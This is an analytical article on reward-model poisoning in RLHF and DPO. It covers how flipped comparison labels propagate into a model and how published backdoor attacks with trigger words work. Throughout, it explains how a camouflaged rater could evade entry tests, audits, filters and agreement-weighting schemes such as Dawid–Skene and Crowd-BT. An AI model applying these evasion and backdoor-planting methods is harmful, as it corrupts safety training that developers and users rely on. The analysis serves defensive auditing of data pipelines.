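# Malicious raters with high agreement scores and the poisoning of reward models

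## How comparisons train a reward model, and what one rater can change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and afterward it tends to reproduce whatever that writing contained, harmful or useful. Developers then pay people, usually called annotators, labelers or raters, to choose the better of two answers from the model. The developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which can score any answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

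This procedure does not establish that a rater is honest. Developers often check how well a rater's choices match those of researchers or other raters, and a rater with a high agreement rate looks trustworthy. But that rater could still lie about a few comparisons that matter. The effect of those lies depends on how the comparisons are used to train the reward model.

### From the rater's screen to a score

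*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its early data. A worker typed a message to a model, saw two replies, picked one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The worker could also say how strong the preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so each training example contained only the prompt, the two replies and which one the worker picked.

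*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Raters ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. A rater who moves the worst of nine answers to the top reverses eight pairs at once. But the training loss averages over all the pairs of a prompt, so a long ranking carries no more weight than a short one.

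The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links those numbers to choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the difference between the scores, called the margin, matters. Raters are predicted to pick A 50% of the time at a margin of 0, about 73% at a margin of 1, and about 95% at a margin of 3. Bai and colleagues tested such predictions and found them very accurate for reward models trained on helpfulness data alone, and slightly under-confident when harmlessness data was mixed in.

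Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The "winner" is whichever answer the label names. Suppose A scores 2, B scores 1, and A is the better answer. With an honest label, the loss is 0.31, and the training step raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If a rater deliberately reverses the label, which is called a flip, the loss becomes 1.31, and the step lowers A's score and raises B's in proportion to 0.73.

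The flipped label in this example produces a gradient 2.7 times as large as the honest label would. The ratio is e raised to the margin, so it is about 1 for a near-tie and about 20 at a margin of 3. This advantage shrinks as flips reduce the margin, because the gradient from each honest label grows. For a group of comparisons that the reward model cannot tell apart, if a share q of the labels favour the better answer, the loss is lowest where σ(margin) = q. If the honest raters are unanimous and flips make up 10% of the labels, the margin settles at log 9, or about 2.2, and the better answer still scores well above the other. The order reverses only when flips make up more than half of the labels.

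This calculation is idealised, since a real network shares its parameters across all kinds of comparison and rarely trains until the loss reaches its minimum. But it suggests that a small number of flipped labels could matter where honest labels are scarce. The poisoning rate, which is the share of all training comparisons that an attacker has corrupted, can be tiny even when flipped labels are the majority for one kind of comparison.

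### From the score to the finished model

The language model in training is called the policy. In the classic version of RLHF an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains it against the reward model. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity that Ouyang and colleagues maximised is, at its core,

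r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy's probability of giving that answer and π₀ the same probability before this stage began. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its size. Without some such brake the policy can end up exploiting errors in the reward model.

No rater takes part at this stage. OpenAI ran PPO for InstructGPT on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so a flipped comparison could affect the policy only through the reward model's scores for answers that no rater had seen. A flip's influence can spread because the reward model generalises from its training data. It can also fade, because the policy has to write the sort of answer the flip favours before a high score can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr (2023) observed both effects in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human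 Feedback*. They corrupted reward models fairly easily but found it surprisingly hard to carry the corruption through to the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, write its loss as

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(winner) / π₀(winner) ) − log( π(loser) / π₀(loser) ) ] ).

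This is the reward model's loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. A flipped comparison now acts directly on the policy, raising the probability of the worse answer relative to the better one. It may also affect the policy twice under the recipe Banerjee and colleagues used. They first trained each model to imitate the winning answers and then applied DPO to the same comparisons, so the model would learn to copy the bad answer before learning to prefer it. There is also no separate reward model whose scores an auditor could test before policy training.

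### What a rater controls

In Anthropic's early data collection, the same workers wrote the prompts and labelled the answers, and Rando and Tramèr designed their attack around that arrangement. Their attacker writes a harmful request, adds a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. They note that a developer could instead have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. They also assume that the prompts from the comparisons are reused during PPO, so that the policy trains on requests containing the secret word.

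InstructGPT would have given such an attacker less control over the prompts. Its raters wrote prompts for the first models, but most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the PPO prompts came only from customers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, consider such limits realistic because annotators can typically change only the rankings. They add that an odd word such as "SUDO" in the training data is easy to spot. A rater who controls only the label has to work with the prompts and answers they are given.

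A rater's influence also depends on how many comparisons they label. When Bai and colleagues identified their most prolific contributors, about 20 workers had supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of 4% each. In a collection of 100,000 comparisons, a rater with that share labels 4,000. If this rater flips one in twenty, they flip 200 comparisons, a poisoning rate of 0.2%.

All of those flips enter the training data only if nobody else labels the same comparisons, and collecting one label per comparison appears to be common. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on reward modelling, uses MultiPref, a public dataset with four labels for each comparison, but keeps only one of the four at random to imitate typical RLHF data collection. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of raters, reports that few preference datasets preserve several people's labels for the same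 item. In PRISM, another public dataset, no two people rate the same item.

When several raters vote on a comparison, a flipped label affects the result only if it wins the vote. Suppose three people label each comparison, and each honest rater independently picks the better answer with some fixed probability. The table gives the chance that the worse answer is recorded as the winner.

| Chance that an honest rater picks the better answer | Majority vote, three honest raters | Majority vote, one of the three flips | Unanimous votes only, one of the three flips |
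|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7% | 10% | 0.25% |
| 80% | 10% | 36% | 4% |
| 55% | 43% | 70% | 20% |

Majority voting stops most flips on clear-cut comparisons but relatively few on near-ties, where the attacker needs only one of the two honest raters to make a mistake. A stricter rule stops many of the remaining flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, describes a pipeline with three annotators per pair that discards any pair with less than 70% agreement. Two votes against one is 67%, so a single dissenter is enough to get the pair discarded. In the 80% row of the table, a flip would remove the comparison 96% of the time, compared with 48% with three honest raters. A malicious rater in that pipeline could hardly ever get a wrong preference into the training data, but could keep correct ones out.

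Some developers also weight votes by each rater's past agreement, which changes this arithmetic in favour of whoever agrees most.

### Bias, triggers and camouflage

An attacker may want a general bias, meaning a shift in the policy's behaviour on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues chose longer answers as their example because companies charge for model output by length, so a wordier model costs its users more. Their attack flips comparisons in which raters honestly preferred the shorter answer. It favours pairs that differ greatly in length and avoids pairs with a large margin, because flipping those would damage the model's safety training and draw attention.

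The other goal is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger word or phrase switches on in a model that otherwise acts normally. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the reward model is meant to score the harmless answer higher when the prompt is clean, and the harmful answer higher when the same prompt ends in the secret word. The good behaviour on clean prompts is deliberate, because it hides the backdoor from ordinary tests. A rater who cannot write prompts can still use a trigger that other people's prompts already contain, such as "How" at the start of a question, which Wang and colleagues used.

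Both goals suit a camouflaged rater, a malicious rater who labels most comparisons as an honest one would and corrupts only chosen ones, but neither experiment included such a rater. Rando and Tramèr altered a share of Anthropic's finished dataset, usually at random. Wang and colleagues used a clean reward model to search an entire dataset for the best labels to flip. A working rater sees only the comparisons in one queue and would have to guess the margins. The experiments therefore show what corrupted data does to a model, but not whether one rater could have produced that data unnoticed.

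A label that looks wrong is weak evidence of poisoning, because careless raters also produce many wrong labels. If their errors are random, they pull the labels towards an even split and shrink margins across the board, without favouring any particular kind of answer. Deliberate flips all push in the same direction, so a hundred of them can teach the reward model to favour a particular kind of answer when a hundred random errors could not.

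Sincere disagreement is harder to separate from malice, because it can be just as consistent. *Whose Gold?* reports that two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that whether a developer should count such disagreement as error depends on what the raters are for. If they stand in for the designers, a label that departs from the designers' view is wrong, and disagreement is noise. If they represent a population's opinions, or have some authority of their own to decide how the system should behave, disagreement is to be expected and an outvoted rater has done nothing wrong. A label is a flip only if the rater intentionally marks as better an answer that he or she believes is worse. An auditor can look for patterns in the labels, but the data do not include the rater's beliefs.

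### Human labels beside AI labels

Human raters no longer supply all the comparisons. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found a growing reliance on model-generated data, along with little disclosure in recent reports about how developers collect human feedback. Price is one obvious reason. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one or two cents, even when an AI judge is polled 32 times per pair and the majority answer is used. In their tests, human data never overtook synthetic data on summarization, and it did so on helpfulness only at a budget of $13,000 and for two of the three models.

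The leading developers still use human raters. Google (2026) lists human-preference data in its public summary of Gemini's training data. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that it engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. If AI judges take over the routine comparisons, one rater's share of the whole dataset falls, but that rater's share of the safety comparisons may not, and could well rise if developers still give those to people.

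## How developers screen raters and check their labels

To judge a rater's labels, a developer has to compare them with something. Coyne describes two common choices, "gold" labels, which the designers supply themselves, and the labels of other raters. Developers have made these comparisons before hiring a rater, on finished batches of work, during a project, and after all the labels had been collected. Most of the detailed public accounts date from 2022 and 2023, and the leading labs may work quite differently now.

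### Entry tests

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive content in prompts and answers that the researchers had already labelled, with a cutoff of 75% agreement. They also ranked several answers to customer prompts, with a cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own rankings. In a writing test, they answered delicate prompts and the researchers graded the results from 1 to 7, with a cutoff of 6. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. All the cutoffs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice by judgment.

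A candidate could therefore disagree with the researchers on a quarter of the comparisons and still get the job. People often disagree about which answer is better. In an earlier summarization project, even researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The InstructGPT raters who passed the test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired from the same vendors without any test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may not have labelled comparable material, but nothing in these figures suggests that the test made raters more consistent with each other.

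For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University collected comparisons of answers to provocative and often harmful requests. A Chinese labelling company, AIJet Data, recruited the raters. Candidates had to match the research team's answers on at least 90% of a test. About 200 people applied and 70 remained. The pass mark was higher than OpenAI's, but the two are not directly comparable because agreement depends on how hard the questions are.

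Bai and colleagues invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate answers for Anthropic. They spot-checked the conversations of the most prolific workers and kept working with people whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They did not filter raters by agreement. They guessed that people who write well also judge answers well, and writing was easier to check than labels. They also hoped that a large and diverse dataset would be worth as much as a smaller one with stricter checks.

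The researchers compared their labels with the workers' only in retrospect, on about 320 comparisons, and found that the two groups agreed about 63% of the time on average. They called this poor but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. To stay in that project, a malicious rater would have needed to hold interesting conversations with the model but could have given almost any labels.

A developer can also ask for credentials. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from NVIDIA, a chip maker that also trains language models. Raters needed a relevant degree to label science questions, work experience in software engineering to label code, and fluency in any other language they labeled. These requirements keep out people who cannot judge the answers, but they would not keep out a qualified person with bad intentions. NVIDIA also required every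 rater to justify each preference in one or two sentences. Expertise would make it easier for a malicious rater to write a plausible reason for a wrong choice.

Some entry tests are too short to measure even competence well. *SafeTutors* (2026), an academic benchmark of AI tutors, gave crowd workers a ten-question test with a pass mark of about eight, and 24 of 33 passed. If eight correct answers are enough, a rater who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing.

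### Audits of finished batches

BeaverTails had the most explicit audit of the documented projects. AIJet's quality team reviewed every item in each finished batch, then passed the batch to the researchers. The researchers checked at least 10% of the items and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of those labels. At least two researchers had to inspect a batch before rejecting it. Ji and colleagues did not demand full agreement because they thought it was unrealistic and too expensive, and could push raters toward the researchers' own biases.

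In their audit, the researchers rejected every batch during the first two weeks, and AIJet urgently asked for meetings. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Much of the improvement came from splitting the task in two. Raters first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm to label it safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

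It is unclear which of these judgments the 90% refers to. If two raters each match a reference on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they should match each other 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Even if they never made an error on the same question, they would match 80% of the time. The raters in BeaverTails agreed with one another on 81.7% of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but on only 62.4% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of the harmlessness comparisons. So the audit's 90% probably describes the safety labels, or else the reviewers accepted any ranking that seemed defensible without first ranking the responses themselves. In either case, the comparisons used to train a reward model had a much looser check than the 90% implies.

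BeaverTails also restricted the comparisons by requiring every answer labeled safe to rank above every answer labeled unsafe in the harmlessness ranking. A rater who wanted to reverse such a pair could flag the safety label as wrong, but the researchers then re-examined the comparison themselves. A malicious rater could still reverse pairs in which both answers had the same safety label. The rater could also try to corrupt the safety labels in the first stage, where each answer received an average of about three labels from different people.

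*HelpSteer* (2023), which describes NVIDIA's first dataset of this kind, reports that the company's vendor, Scale AI, gave every annotation at least two human reviews in addition to automated checks. Reviewing every annotation covers the labels that a sample would miss, but the reviewers still have to decide whether an unexpected preference is a mistake or an opinion.

### Removing raters during the project

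*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes NVIDIA's next dataset, reports that about 1,000 raters took part. The vendor removed annotations from people it considered "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement with others, but the paper gives no cutoff for either judgment. Anthropic also banned a small number of workers for very low-quality data during its 2022 collection, without stating a threshold.

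Academic projects are more open about their numbers, though they are not evidence of what AI companies do. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) had eight Mechanical Turk workers label each Reddit post as for Brexit, against it or neither. Agreement in the first two large batches was well below what the team expected from its trials. The team found that a few prolific workers were labelling without reading, although the project required an approval rating of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. These workers had kept their high ratings apparently because other employers on the platform were reluctant to reject bad work.

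The researchers then calculated how often each worker matched the majority of the other workers. They flagged anyone below 25% as malicious and had other people redo that person's work, which raised agreement from 0.75 to 0.87 in one batch and from 0.71 to 0.91 in the other. For later batches they admitted only workers with at least 20 earlier labels and a match rate of at least 50%. These cutoffs are suited to catching people who want to be paid without doing the work, but a camouflaged rater would easily pass both. Someone who guesses evenly among three options matches the majority about a third of the time, so the first cutoff would miss many random guessers and the second would catch most of them.

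Attention checks, which are questions with obvious answers hidden among the real ones, are also unlikely to catch a malicious rater, who has to read the answers carefully anyway to decide which comparisons to corrupt. *PlaylistEval* (2026), an academic benchmark for AI judges of video, made 10% of its items attention checks and discarded all the ratings of any worker who failed.

### Filtering the finished labels

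A developer can also keep all its raters and discard the labels or comparisons on which they disagree. NVIDIA did this for *HelpSteer2*. Three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most. It then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining scores still differed by more than 2 points. Across all stages, the company and its vendor discarded roughly half of all annotations.

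*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes its filter for direct comparisons in enough detail for readers to work out what one malicious rater could do to it. Three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. NVIDIA kept the three most similar labels and dropped the comparison if those three spanned more than 2 points. Otherwise it averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. It did not train on comparisons that came out at 0.

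The table shows some invented cases in which the second answer is better, so an honest rater should give a positive number.

| Honest labels | Malicious label | Labels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | −3 | −3, 2, 3 | Dropped, because the labels span 6 points |
| 1, 1 | −1 | −1, 1, 1 | Not used, because the average rounds to 0 |
| 2, 2, 3 | −3 | 2, 2, 3 | Correct preference enters training |
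| −1, −1, 2 | −1 | −1, −1, −1 | Wrong preference enters training |

Under this rule, a comparison with three usable labels enters training only if all three favour the same answer. Labels that favour different answers can stay within 2 points of each other only if each is −1 or 1. Their average is then a third of a point above or below zero, which rounds to 0, so the comparison is left out. One malicious rater can therefore reverse a comparison only when two honest raters also chose the wrong answer, as in the last row. Fewer than 10% of the comparisons had fewer than three usable labels, and those had less protection.

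When only three people label a comparison, one flipped label can keep it out of training, as under the 70% rule in the practitioners' handbook. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used nearly the same filter for the 2025 dataset, but they also removed any comparison that even one rater had marked as "neither response is valid". A rater could use that option to reduce the number of correct examples in a small category without ever recording a wrong preference.

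Filtering also changes the meaning of published agreement figures. NVIDIA measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. NVIDIA uses a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after the company dropped outlying labels and disputed comparisons, and to 0.878 after it also dropped comparisons that came out at 0. These increases came from filtering the data, and the raters themselves were no more reliable. For the 2025 dataset, NVIDIA reports 0.890 after filtering and credits strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filter, but the figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

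The filter removes many comparisons because of honest disagreement, so a few extra disputes caused by a malicious rater would hardly stand out. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters favoured different answers on 24% of comparisons in HelpSteer2 and about 39% in MultiPref, not counting those where no rater had more than a slight preference. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), an academic benchmark labelled by a small group of PhD students, the researchers discarded 15% of the samples because the students could not reach a consensus.

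People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%), so the paper tested its models only on the stronger preferences. Anthropic's 2022 dataset also left out the weakest preferences. This kind of filter removes noise from honest raters, but it relies on the strength each rater reports. If nobody else labels the comparison, a malicious rater can get a flipped label through the filter by claiming a strong preference.

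### What the leading labs disclose

The survey by Chalkidis, last updated in September 2025, covers what each company has disclosed. OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and later models added nothing to the InstructGPT account of how the company chose raters. According to Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, outside data-work platforms engage and manage the workers. Google had published no information on how it trains or screens raters for Gemini, and Chalkidis found nothing on rater selection for Google's Gemma models or Alibaba's Qwen.

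Meta has disclosed a little more. For Llama 2, in 2023, it tested candidates on their understanding of its guidelines, their handling of sensitive topics, and their reading and writing. But Meta described this test for the people who wrote example answers, and it is unclear whether the raters who compared answers also took it. For Llama 3, Meta reported that it removed comparisons in which the two answers were similar. That would remove some near-ties, but it does not assess the raters.

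NVIDIA's 2025 paper appears to be the most recent detailed account from a developer. It covers more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI and Translated, a translation company, recruited and managed them. But the paper is a poor guide to safety work because NVIDIA filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers before the raters saw them.

The leading labs may have strict checks that they keep private or leave to vendors. An outside auditor cannot tell from the published documents what agreement rate a rater at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google needs today, or whether anyone calculates agreement separately for safety comparisons.

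### What each check can detect

An entry test takes place before the attack starts, and candidates know they are being tested, so a malicious rater can pass by answering honestly. Raising the pass mark selects people who can predict the researchers' preferences. That skill is useful in an honest rater, but a malicious one could use it to choose wrong answers deliberately.

A batch audit can catch only what falls in its sample, and its pass mark determines how much disagreement it tolerates. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 comparisons, ten of which have flipped labels, and reviewers check 100 at random. They have about a 65% chance of drawing at least one flip, but a 90% pass mark allows up to ten disagreements in the sample, so one or two flips will rarely cause them to reject the batch. To raise concern, a flip would have to look suspicious in itself. A dangerous answer marked as better than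 a polite refusal might well look suspicious, but a slightly worse summary marked as the better one would not.

Checks during the project can cover more of a rater's work, but they need enough labels from each person and enough overlap with other people. In HelpSteer2, two raters seldom labelled the same set of items. The 2025 dataset has 40,476 comparisons, each labelled by three to five people, for an average of roughly 19 to 32 per rater. With 25 labels and a true agreement rate of 80%, the estimated rate has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Giving each rater so few comparisons also limits the damage one person can do, since 25 comparisons are only 0.06% of the dataset. A rater with thousands of labels can do far more harm, though their agreement rate is easier to estimate.

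Filters work on one comparison at a time. If other raters repeatedly outvote a rater's flipped labels, the filter discards those labels, but the rater stays in the pool unless someone counts the discarded labels by rater. An auditor should ask for the unfiltered labels, with rater identifiers, because the cleaned dataset will have lost most of the disagreements that might reveal a pattern.

An overall agreement rate can mislead even when it is calculated from the raw labels. In a small validation study for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models use stored preferences, two people agreed on 97.75% of their judgments on one question. Each person gave the same answer almost every time, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, and kappa was slightly below zero. The high percentage reflected agreement about the common case and was no evidence that they agreed about the exceptions.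 Only about 7% of the training prompts for InstructGPT's reward model had sensitive content, so a rater's overall agreement rate in that project would have depended mostly on how they labelled the other prompts.

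## How agreement weighting gives some raters more influence

Instead of removing raters who fall below an agreement cutoff, a developer can keep everyone and give more influence to those who agree more often with the rest. This makes better use of labels from honest raters with different levels of skill. But it also lets a malicious rater gain influence by agreeing with the others on ordinary comparisons, then use it on a few chosen ones.

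The public accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA do not give a formula for agreement weights. The evidence comes from academic methods and from experiments in which researchers attacked those methods on simpler labelling tasks.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They designed it for medical records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true answer may be unknown. The Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. With two possible labels, the table is determined by how often the rater picks A when A is the better answer and how often the rater picks B when B is better.

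The developer knows neither the error rates nor the true labels, so the procedure estimates each from the other:

1. Guess the true label of every comparison, for example by majority vote.
2. Calculate how often each rater matches those guesses, which gives a first table of error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each label is true. An accurate rater's vote now moves this probability more than an inaccurate rater's vote.
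4. Recalculate the error rates from the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, let p be the share of comparisons in which A is truly better. Let L(A) be the chance of seeing exactly these votes if A is better, which is the product of the raters' individual chances of voting as they did, and let L(B) be the same for B. Then

P(A is better) = p · L(A) / ( p · L(A) + (1 − p) · L(B) ).

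Multiplying the chances together assumes that raters make their mistakes independently.

The procedure can favour one rater. Suppose X, Y and Z label the same ten comparisons. They all agree on four. X disagrees with the other two on one comparison, Y on two and Z on three. Measured against the majority vote, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. For simplicity, assume that A and B are equally likely to be better and that each rater is equally accurate in both cases. On the comparison where X disagrees, the odds for Y and Z's answer are (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3) = 9.3, and the odds for X's answer are 0.9/0.1 = 9. These are nearly equal, so Y and Z get only about half the credit for the comparison, and their estimated accuracies fall.

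| | X | Y | Z | Chance that X is right when Y and Z disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 80% | 70% | 49% |
| One round later | 89% | 76% | 63% | 61% |
| When the estimates settle | 100% | 70% | 60% | 100% |

It takes more than a hundred rounds to get close to the last row, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure". X began only one comparison ahead of Y, but the procedure ended up treating X's labels as the correct answers. If X had flipped that one label on purpose, the procedure would have treated the flipped label as correct and counted the honest labels as mistakes by Y and Z. Such an extreme result is less likely in real datasets, which have more raters and comparisons, but the same feedback occurs in them.

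Agreement weighting usually helps when raters are honest. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which three, five or seven annotators voted on each item. Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting when some annotators were adversarial, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more often when none were. But each simulated annotator made errors at a fixed rate, so the simulation did not test raters who behave well on most items and badly on a chosen few.

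### What one vote is worth

With the same simplifying assumptions as in the example (even prior odds, symmetric errors and independent votes), the Dawid–Skene calculation becomes a weighted vote. A rater with estimated accuracy q contributes

log( q / (1 − q) )

to the side they vote for, and the side with the larger total wins.

| Estimated accuracy | Value of one vote |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 |
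| 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

A rater at 0.95 has a vote weight of 2.94, which is more than the combined 2.54 of three raters at 0.70 but less than the 3.39 of four. Against three, the model would estimate only about a 60% chance that the lone rater is right, but it would still record that rater's answer as the label.

This rule is correct if each rater's estimated accuracy holds for the comparison being scored. A camouflaged rater's estimate of 0.95 is an average over everything they have labelled, but their accuracy is zero on the comparisons they choose to corrupt. On those comparisons, the model adds 2.94 to the wrong side.

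A vote's weight also rises steeply near the top of the agreement scale. A rater who improves from 0.95 to 0.99 can outvote five raters at 0.70 instead of three. Collusion adds to malicious raters' influence because the model treats two matching votes as independent evidence. Two malicious raters at 0.95 who always flip the same comparisons have a combined weight of 5.89, enough to outvote six raters at 0.70.

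Some weighting schemes are less steep. If votes count in proportion to accuracy, one rater can never outvote two others who do better than chance, because the two accuracies add up to more than 1 and no single accuracy can exceed 1. The retail simulation also included a simpler reliability-weighted vote, and with three votes per item it gave the same results as majority voting. Such a scheme gives a malicious rater little extra influence, but it also loses most of the benefit of knowing who is accurate.

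### Weights inside the Bradley–Terry model

Dawid–Skene settles the labels before any model trains on them. A developer can instead put each rater's reliability directly into the formula that links scores to choices. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, did this for ranking tasks, such as ordering documents by reading difficulty. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each rater a quality parameter η, the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference. If m is the margin between answers A and B, the probability that the rater picks A is

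η · σ(m) + (1 − η) · σ(−m).

At η = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At η = 0.5 the rater picks A half the time whatever the scores are, so their labels have no effect. At η = 0 the model reverses every label, so a rater who always lies is as useful as one who never does. Chen, Bennett and colleagues use "malicious" for raters who are wrong most of the time. A camouflaged rater is right most of the time and would have an η close to 1.

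The formula lets us calculate how much a trusted rater's flipped label affects a reward model. The table compares the gradient from one flipped label with that from one honest label on a similar comparison. The middle column uses the ordinary model, which counts all raters equally. In the last column, the malicious rater has η = 0.95 and the honest rater has η = 0.70.

| Margin | Flip relative to honest label, equal raters | Flip relative to honest label, Crowd-BT |
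|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 20 | 17 |

The weighting more than doubles the malicious rater's relative influence on near-ties. It slightly reduces that influence on clear-cut comparisons, because Crowd-BT assumes that even a good rater can make mistakes, and a label that contradicts a large margin is probably a mistake. So an attacker facing Crowd-BT would gain most by corrupting close comparisons, where a flipped label also looks least suspicious.

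To save money, Crowd-BT can also choose the next pair and the next rater together, based on the rater's estimated quality and the uncertainty about the pair. Chen, Bennett and colleagues report that this reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the labelling cost. A developer using it would tend to send uncertain comparisons to the most trusted raters. A malicious rater with a good record would then cast more votes, in addition to having each vote count for more, and many of those votes would be on near-ties.

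Two recent papers study rater quality in pairwise comparisons. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines the Bradley–Terry model with a Bayesian estimate of each rater's quality. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several models that give more influence to raters with high estimated precision. These methods rank a fixed set of items, whereas a reward model has to score answers that were not in its training data.

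*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests training reward models with the loss from each rater's labels multiplied by a reliability score. The score depends largely on whether raters make the same choice when a question comes back later, in different words or with the answers in a different order. A malicious rater who follows a fixed rule about which answers to promote could be very consistent by this measure. Other methods, such as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), weight each comparison instead of each rater.

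### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

The clearest published example of agreement weighting for language models is Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, introduced in July 2026. They object that ordinary training treats a 3–2 vote exactly like a 5–0 vote. RGPO uses Dawid–Skene to decide which answer won, and then reduces the effect of comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. It works as follows:

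1. Convert each rater's judgment into a vote for A, a vote for B or a tie.
2. Run Dawid–Skene with these three options. The most probable outcome becomes the label. If that outcome is a tie, drop the comparison.
3. Give each rater a reliability score, which is the average of three numbers from their table: how often they are right when A is better, when B is better and when the answers tie.
4. For each comparison, add up the reliability scores of the raters who chose A and of those who chose B, leaving out votes for a tie. Divide by the total to get the two sides' shares, P and 1 − P.
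5. Calculate the consistency s = 1 − H, where H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P). H is the entropy of the vote. It is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote.
6. Multiply the DPO loss for that comparison by the weight ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1). The default value of λ is 1.

The reliability scores in step 3 differ from ordinary accuracies. A rater who always picks the better answer but never votes for a tie has zero accuracy on true ties, so cannot score above 0.67. For simplicity, we can still treat the scores as accuracies in the earlier example of one rater at 0.95 against three at 0.70. Step 2 uses the full error rates and picks the lone rater's answer, because that rater's 2.94 exceeds the other three's combined 2.54. Step 4 uses the scores themselves, which give the lone rater only 0.95 out of 3.05, or 31%. The consistency is then 0.105 and the weight 0.55. RGPO therefore trains the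 policy towards an answer opposed by three of the four raters, who hold 69% of the total reliability in step 4.

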